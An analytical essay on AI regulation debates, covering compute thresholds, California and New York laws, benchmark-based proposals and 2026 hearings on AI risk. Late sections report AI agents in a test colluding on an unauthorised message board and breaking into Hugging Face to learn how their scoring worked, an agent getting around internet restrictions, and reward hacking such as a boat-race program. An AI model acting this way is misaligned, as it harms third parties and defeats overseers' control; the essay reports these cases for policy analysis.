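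The weak point of both arguments is that only cautious users adopt AI slowly. A hospital may spend three years testing a diagnostic system, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, and an AI company can immediately use it to write the code for the next one. Slow adoption therefore protects well against medical accidents, but much less well against misuse or AI research that speeds itself up. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. LeCun similarly told the senators that good people with AI far outnumber bad ones and have more resources. This reasoning works for spam, where stopping most attacks is a success, but less well for a pandemic, which a single attack could cause.

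In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with people who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years. The two groups have nearly opposite forecasts, but they agreed that a very strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also supported some of the same policies, agreeing that governments should be able to follow what AI companies are doing and should watch for a secret acceleration of AI research.

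### How officials used the doubt

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired LeCun's hearing, said that from late 2022 until about May 2023, people had argued that scale would decide which companies succeeded, but that the argument then switched. Cheap, freely available models had made it possible to enter the field for much less money, which made him more worried. According to Hendrix's transcript, he warned that such models had lowered the barrier for foreign governments that wanted AI for military and intelligence work.

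Two years later, David Sacks used similar evidence to reassure people. Sacks, an investor, was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He meant predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence.

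In a text reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks argued that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were developing different strengths. He referred to the latest releases but never named GPT-5. He praised "strong improvement" in quality and price, and did not say that scaling had failed. He also thought AGI was overhyped, noting that people still had to give models their goals and check their output. He added that the situation "could change".

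His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks was right about the competition, and it continued in 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI traded the lead on ARC-AGI-3. But this is weak evidence against a rapid takeoff, because under that theory the leader pulls away once AI does most of the research. Suppose one company is three months ahead. If AI then made research ten times as fast, those three months would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Both sides should expect a close race before that point. Russell's fear doesn't require a single leader either, since several companies could each build a system they can't control.

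Krishnan's claim has less to support it. One product launch could not have proved much about AGI in either direction. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* responded to the general disappointment by noting that GPT-5 was not a much bigger model and that it fitted METR's trend exactly. The article warned that people like Sacks might now have "a false sense of security". Epoch AI's index kept rising into 2026, which supports this warning.

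The administration had also chosen its policy before GPT-5 came out. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety after taking office. It credited Sacks and Krishnan with work on the AI Action Plan that followed. Doubts about AGI helped defend this approach, but they can't have been the original reason for it.

Sacks's later statements point the same way. In January, Fortune (2026) described him as equating calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI. By June he was the "former" AI czar, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026), though Axios still called him a White House adviser in July. That month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several tests, and Sacks said, "This is concerning," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance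 bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Sacks cited the fact that several models were about equally good as a reason for light regulation in 2025, and in 2026 he cited a Chinese model that was about as good as the American ones as a reason for the same policy. He can fairly say that competition among American companies, which he had welcomed, is different from losing to China. But if he recommends the same policy whether AI progress looks unthreatening or alarming, then the policy does not rest on his doubts about AGI.

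### Whether "AGI is far off" supports waiting

Suppose that early preparation costs $C$ and would prevent damage of $D$ if dangerous systems arrived before the rules were ready. If the probability of that is $p$, preparing is worthwhile when

$$pD > C.$$

With $D$ at $100 billion, a sceptic who puts $p$ at 5% should support anything that costs less than $5 billion. That would easily pay for government experts, a register of large models and some safety research. A ban on large training runs that delayed $50 billion worth of medical and other benefits would need a $p$ above 50%. Someone who believes AGI is far off therefore has good reason to oppose expensive restrictions, but should still support cheaper measures. Russell argued for cheap preparation, writing that it is better to prepare early and find there was plenty of time.

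Preparation also takes a long time. Benjamin Jensen, a military strategist who testified with LeCun, compared regulating AI to the work of the FDA. He thought it would take "a generation at least" to work out what companies must report and how inspectors should check it. LeCun guessed that human-level AI was a decade or two away. If both were right, Congress might start preparing in 2023 and still not finish before human-level AI arrived.

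The argument for waiting is stronger when early rules would probably be the wrong ones. Russell himself mentioned that the European Union had to add a section to its draft AI Act because its drafters had not considered language models. He took this as a reason to create an agency that can change its rules quickly, but someone who distrusts agencies could instead conclude that regulators should wait until the technology is better understood.

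Any policy that relies on a current weakness of AI needs regular review. In 2023 Russell wrote that language models could not deliberate for long before answering, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model about 14 months later. LeCun expected that systems capable of real planning would appear over the following decade and would be very different from language models. By 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving slightly more planning problems than a conventional planner. LeCun himself had told the senators that extrapolating from the limitations of current models would be a mistake.

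AI can also do great harm without being AGI. Russell cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which, in an hour, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it doesn't show how much the chatbots added. But this danger depends on the biological information a model can provide, and a model that does most office jobs badly could still provide enough.

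### Whether unreliable systems need stricter rules than powerful ones

Unreliability and power call for different rules, and the examples below show why a legislator can't choose between them in general.

| | Often makes mistakes | Rarely makes mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited ability | Wrongly refuses a loan or invents a quotation | Does little harm unless somebody misuses it |
| Great ability | Misreads its task while controlling a company's computers | Does exactly what a malicious owner asks |

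The appeals and accountability that Bender proposes are the natural remedy for the refused loan. The bank may not fix the problem unprompted, because the applicant suffers from the mistake and the bank may never learn of it. When the system's owner is malicious, appeals come too late, and better accuracy makes matters worse because a reliable assistant is more useful to a criminal. In that case, the law has to control who can get the system or which requests it will carry out. How strict either kind of rule should be depends on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone.

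Russell argues most directly that the case to fear is a system that combines both problems, having great ability but still making mistakes. He described how an average player could use an unusual but legal style to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. He concluded that systems that look superhuman may fail in situations unlike their training data. A company might give such a system a lot of authority because of its excellent record, and only discover the blind spot afterwards.

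He also suspected that language models pick up human goals, such as persuading people, by imitating human writing, and that developers have no way to find out which goals. This was speculation, based partly on a Microsoft chatbot that kept telling a journalist to leave his wife. He had better grounds for saying that training on human feedback reduces bad behaviour without eliminating it. He compared such methods to nuclear reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

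Ding gave the senators a smaller example. Researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat race, and it learned to crash the boat because that scored more than finishing. The program was good at getting points, but the researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. A more capable program would not have helped, because it would have found an even more effective way to score without racing.

Senator Marco Rubio of Florida, the committee's senior Republican, pointed out that a country doesn't need the best AI to rely on it, and asked whether a ruler might start a war because a flawed system advised that the time was right. Jensen shared the concern but thought better data could also steady leaders. LeCun considered language models too unreliable for military planning. Jensen disagreed, arguing that even a model that only retrieves knowledge can help planners define a problem. Unreliability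 may therefore not keep these systems out of dangerous work, since some users will accept it in return for the help.

This is also why harm can grow while models become more accurate. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 small tasks a day, and it fails at 5% of them. If each failure costs $100, the daily loss is $5,000. A better agent fails at only 1%, so the company gives it 100,000 tasks, including some important ones. The average failure now costs $1,000, and the daily loss is $1 million. The company may still profit because the successful work is worth more too, but customers and strangers may bear part of the loss without sharing in the gain. Ding recommended keeping a human in the loop for intelligence work. If each person could properly check 30 tasks a day, checking 100,000 would take a few thousand people.

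## Laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate

Several laws aimed at the most powerful models identify them by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. The idea comes from the scaling laws. If more compute lowers a model's loss, and a lower loss makes the model more capable, then dangerous abilities should appear first in the largest training runs. Anyone who thinks compute is only weakly linked to capability therefore has reason to object to compute thresholds as well as to the companies' scaling strategy.

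### Estimating a model's compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts with the formula $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

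just under the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on the same text, needs $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ and is above it.

The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 3% below the European line. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give $3.2 \times 10^{26}$, but most of those operations never happened. The formula also leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, and the estimate doesn't include post-training, so the true total could be on either side of the line.

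### The rules and their status

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the American and European rules as of 2024. The California entry in the table follows the enacted text of the law, as copied in the AGORA database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Law | Compute threshold | Additional test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
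| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Regulators can also use benchmarks and other indicators | Duties for these models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | The same revenue test | Takes effect January 2027 |

The executive order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. In Europe, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

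California has two tiers of duties. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations has only the lighter duties. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations has none of these duties.

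New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and negotiated changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended law adopts California's revenue test and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York now also follows California's definition of a frontier model, which doesn't mention distillation.

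Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that legislators dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents.

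The California and New York laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Posner points out in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* that neither state lets regulators pause the release of a model or order its developer to fix it.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect.

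Supporters of compute thresholds defend them on practical grounds. A company planning a training run that costs millions of dollars has to calculate the compute anyway, so a regulator can ask for the figure before training starts and require better protection against theft during the run. The firms that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares most small developers and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate, using an optimistic rental price, that $10^{25}$ operations cost about $7 million and $10^{26}$ about $70 million.

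They would use the threshold only to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. The EU regulates online platforms in a similar way, by requiring risk assessments from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though a platform of that size may be harmless.

Their general rule is that a crude measure should trigger inexpensive requirements. If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, a notification requirement costs its developer little, but a ban on release could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

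### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but did worse on a public leaderboard than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, and Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations for Falcon and $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama, so the better model still used only about a fifth as much compute. Hooker attributes such results to better data and training methods. In about two years, the best leaderboard score among models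 of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%.

Hooker also lists things that a count of training operations misses. A model can write out its reasoning, try a problem many times, search a database or use other software, and none of this adds to the count. She cites estimates that some of these techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Safety training can make a model much less dangerous while barely changing the count.

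The executive order's separate compute threshold for biology models shows how hard it is to choose a number. By 2024, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had used about six times the threshold, but it was apparently not much more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, because the model would then fall under the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher.

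Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile threshold keeps up with technical progress, but it covers the same share of models every year, regardless of how many are dangerous.

### What reasoning models did to the count

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over a long period. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, about a month after Heim and Koessler last revised their paper.

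The advice to count only pre-training has become harder to defend. The reasons given were that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training usually takes around 1% as much compute, and that re-measuring every adapted version would be a burden. But a law that counted only pre-training would treat GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 as nearly the same model, because their base models are almost equally good. Later training has also grown relative to pre-training. For Olmo 3, it took about 19% as long as pre-training on the same cluster. The EU's drafters had already recommended counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes reinforcement learning.

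Neither law's count includes test-time compute, and adding it wouldn't help much, because reasoning that matters a great deal can barely change the total. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, where $N$ is the model's number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore use $4.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to produce 31 million tokens, the length of Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which took a day and a half. That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model.

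*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute to run models threatens the whole approach of regulating them by training compute, because it could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. A threshold that combined training and inference compute would depend on how each customer uses the model, which nobody knows when training ends. But the paper also argues that the problem has a limit, since someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to make good use of most of it without much more research.

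Developments since then mostly support Hooker. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Jared Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations. If his figure includes all the compute that SB 53 counts, most new models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, aren't "frontier models" under the California law. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but the law wouldn't require a safety report with the models below it.

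The thresholds will probably also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) projected that 165 models would exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed $10^{26}$. The projection predates GPT-5, so it may be too high. But if compute keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing some very capable ones trained efficiently.

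Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is no longer a safe rule for individual models, but it still works reasonably well for companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have both the strongest models and enormous computing budgets. A threshold that places duties on a company for all its capable models would therefore be more robust than one applied to each model separately. SB 53 is between the two, because its compute test identifies the developer but most of its duties apply only to models above the threshold.

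### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California had a larger fight over a compute threshold in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions that a developer had spent at least $10 million adapting. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down any model they controlled. A new state board would have overseen the developers.

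Data centres would have had to verify the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that this rule also depended on the compute threshold. A developer who split a run of $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ operations equally among five unconnected data centres might not have triggered the rule at any of them.

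People's views on scaling didn't predict their views on the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear that AI may soon escape human control, supported it. So did Marcus, although he considered it too weak. LeCun shares Marcus's doubts about language models but opposed the bill, because he thought the dangers were imaginary and the bill would restrict research and open models.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, objected that the bill regulated a general technology instead of its harmful uses, much as IBM had argued in the Senate. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet picture collection helped start the deep-learning boom, thought the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models. She also worried that the shutdown rule would discourage open-source work. Wiener answered critics by pointing to the cost tests, which would have exempted most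 smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of where the model was used.

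His first objection is a sound criticism of compute thresholds but a weak reason for a veto. If small models can be dangerous too, the remedy is to regulate them as well as the large ones. His objection about how models are used is stronger against SB 1047, because the bill attached expensive duties to a crude measure, which Heim and Koessler advise against.

Newsom asked a group of academics that included Li to study the question. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of $10^{26}$. In a statement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Li and the group's other leaders said the law moved towards the "trust but verify" approach in their report. The legislature conceded Newsom's point about size by writing in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and might need another law.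 SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

The threshold survived the criticism, but the duties attached to it became much lighter. Wrongly covering a harmless model now matters less, because its developer mainly has to complete some paperwork. Dangerous models below the threshold are still exempt from these duties.

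### Testing models instead of counting operations

Regulators could measure capability directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers capability a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself, because risk estimates are still very unreliable. The EU AI Act already allows some direct measurement, since regulators can also classify a model by its benchmark results. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that, for this reason, a developer who distils a large model into one below $10^{25}$ FLOP may gain nothing.

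In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed defining frontier models entirely by their benchmark results. He wants an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises stockbrokers under a federal regulator. The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit these models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Other models would be exempt. Hassabis told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year.

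In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus was "genuinely excited" about Hassabis's plan and connected it with the pre-release review he had recommended to Senator Kennedy. But Marcus wanted the number of users to trigger a review, while Hassabis's plan would exempt even a widely used chatbot if it scored below the thresholds. Marcus also wants the review to be independent, transparent and preferably compulsory.

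The proposal to define frontier models by test results has a clear advantage for a legislature that can't settle the dispute about scaling. A model that does well on the tests counts as frontier whether its ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, symbolic tools or a design not yet invented.

But a model's benchmark score depends on how the test is run. Changing the harness almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so whether the model passed a threshold between the two scores would have depended on the harness. The standards body would have to specify the harness, the amount of test-time compute and the number of attempts, and decide what to do when a customer finds a better harness after release.

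Companies may also train their models specifically to do well on the tests. A reader of Marcus's post recalled that Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The reader concluded that good tests have to be secret and changeable, which makes it harder to hold the testers to account. Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests. The body could still publish its methods and results, which would give Marcus part of the transparency he asks for.

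Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a review 30 days before release comes too late to protect a training run from thieves or to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally for months. Compute is still the better measure before training, so a law could use it to decide which models require notice and security at that point, and use tests to decide what happens before release.

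Hassabis's definition also leaves Newsom's objection partly unanswered. A small model trained only on viral genomes might fail every general test and still help somebody make a dangerous virus. The standards body would identify the model only if one of the benchmarks measured that ability separately and the developer had a reason to submit the model.

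## What AI companies say about risk, and how the critics answer

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, two years after he proposed licences for the most capable models. This time the Commerce Committee wanted to know how America could win the AI race. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework because he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

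Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and Altman didn't reject every kind of test before release. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he did not repeat his request for one. Marcus still supported prior approval in 2024, when he told an audience in Seattle that he wanted "something like an FDA-like approval process" for new forms of AI with considerable risks, as well as outside audits, according to GeekWire.

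### The fight over state laws

Two weeks after Altman's testimony, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On the New York State Senate's website, a legislator describes organising a letter, signed by more than 50 of the state's lawmakers, against this moratorium. The US Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can slow a state down but doesn't cancel its laws.

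A company that says it wants "one national standard" could mean any of three things. A federal law could set a minimum that states may add to, or it could replace state laws. If Congress required an audit of large models every two years and New York wanted one every year, New York's rule would stand under the first kind of law and be void under the second. The third possibility is the moratorium, which would have gone further than either by blocking state rules without putting a federal rule in their place.

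The companies disagreed about state regulation. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills, and its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict state rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument", and his company endorsed California's SB 53.

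Meta and Nvidia were more hostile to regulation in general. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and set up its own committee for state elections. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in December 2025 that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. He had also said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI.

### A break-in during a test

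Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers.

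Critics of language models can recognise an old problem here, because the agents pursued a score by means their developers never intended, like the program that crashed its boat for points. But the agents were capable as well as unreliable, since they had to plan, divide up the work and get through a real company's defences.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported. Three days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps:

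1. Evaluators from outside organisations would work inside the companies.
2. The companies would coordinate how fast they develop more capable models.
3. Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside the company might notice a secret message board long before a customer could. But a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so Marcus's demand for compulsory outside review still goes further.

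The second step is harder because one company can't take it alone. A company that waits six months while its rivals continue may lose its customers without making anybody safer. But rivals that agree to slow down risk looking like a cartel, which American competition law forbids, so they need some assurance from the government.

### The accord, two bills and Huang

They got some of that assurance on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Mowshowitz says in *AI #188* that the accord also gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, and asked them to bring in embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so it provides no penalty if a company ignores a dangerous fault that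 an auditor finds.

Marcus answered the same day in a PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). His argument is the stronger one for companies under commercial pressure, because that is when a voluntary promise is most likely to fail. The accord may still help companies that want to act and are only afraid of moving first.

In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, but weaker. He thought that Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse, and that Amodei's later response was better but the situation was still troubling. A company may have good reasons to prefer a weaker bill, such as a better chance of passing it. But Anthropic was offering legislators less than another bill already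 did, just after telling the public that its industry was moving too fast.

Huang also signed the accord, but his reasoning is different. Mowshowitz reports that on Ezra Klein's podcast, Huang treated safety as an engineering problem that he expects the AI companies to solve. If they can't, Huang becomes strict, because he is used to chips, which have to work every time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in effect replied a few days later. He said that the field is "more like psychology than engineering", because developers train AI systems rather than design them. Marcus similarly complains that engineers can formally verify a symbolic program but not a neural network. If they are right, applying Huang's standard for chips to current AI models would keep them off the market.

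### What the witnesses told New York

Kokotajlo was speaking to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. All 51 members sat as one committee, for the first time since 2022, to consider ten bills. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, while Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, came voluntarily. Meta agreed to send a witness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

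Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, but none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%", since none of these would be acceptable. She added that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's copy of the Associated Press report, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Shane Cahill of Meta said he didn't have the figures in front of him.

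Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged, because nobody has a sound method for calculating such a number. Turner's estimate of "roughly one in three" for an AI takeover is also a judgement. But Dwyer's standard demands a lot of OpenAI. Coxon told the same hearing, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." If he is right, no company can make the case that Dwyer requires, and OpenAI should not be training its next model. Dwyer and Coxon disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, and under the present rules OpenAI decides for itself.

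The companies differed over who should make the rules. Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and said that states and cities had a part to play. Alice Friend of Google preferred a comprehensive federal framework and said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). That principle works for a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because American hacking law generally requires intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack.

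Menin also asked about Altman's remark to Politico, published the day before, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer called some risks unacceptable but said OpenAI wants as many people as possible to benefit. Regulators of cars and medicines also accept some bad outcomes, but they answer to the public for that choice, whereas AI companies have so far largely made it themselves.

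The former employees described problems inside the companies. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that AI now writes most of the code and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Kokotajlo pointed out that the agents in the July attack had scored reasonably well on tests of alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what their developers want. He feared that companies would apply "duct tape that will fall off later" and believe they had solved the problem.

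Coxon thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, possibly leading to extinction. He asked for the most advanced models to be developed more slowly. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems, one of the Council's ideas, might help in the short term but would not be enough.

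### Why Marcus wants rules

Marcus, by contrast, still wants outside review before a risky product is widely released, and audits afterwards. His reason also differs. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), written less than three weeks after the hearing, lists the harms he has in mind, including fake pornography of real people, phishing, a wave of hacks that some people were calling "Black October", disinformation, surveillance, governments quietly influencing what chatbots say, and the use of artists' work without payment. He concedes that the effects on employment have been more modest than some people expected.

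Most of these harms involve people misusing an AI system or trusting it too much, and none requires a system that escapes human control. More accurate models would ease the part of Marcus's worry that concerns errors. They would worry Coxon more, because a system that makes fewer mistakes is also harder to stop if it works against people.

Their remedies would also work at different times. A review before release can't prevent an accident like the one in July, because OpenAI was still testing those agents. Slowing training would do little about fake pornography, which people can make with existing models. The Council's main proposals are closer to Marcus's position, despite the headlines about extinction. One would require third-party validation of some AI systems before deployment in the city and let people harmed by AI sue developers under certain circumstances.

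The proposal that best fits the former employees' testimony would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Only insiders could have reported the message board while the agents were still using it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had no part in that decision and didn't know the reason for it. She added that OpenAI protects employees who report safety concerns.

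### Whether warnings of catastrophe are advertising

Some critics suspect that companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. There is some precedent in GPT-2, which got far more attention than its abilities deserved. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. Companies may also say different things to different audiences. Mowshowitz, in *AI #192*, found that what Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing differed from its other rhetoric. The difference doesn't show which version the company believes.

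The events of 2026 fit the charge badly. Hugging Face, the victim, made the July attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then accepted real costs:

- In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.
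- It then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned release, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

A company that only wanted to advertise its product would have no need to withdraw it. But the costs were smaller than the list suggests, because OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as good as Astra and much cheaper. OpenAI also had strong reasons to act besides principle, since its agents had attacked another company. The pauses show that OpenAI took the danger of further incidents seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that Coxon is right about extinction.

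The charge that warnings about AI risk are financially motivated fits the former employees worst. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement in 2024 although he expected to lose his OpenAI shares as a result. Their warnings could still be wrong.

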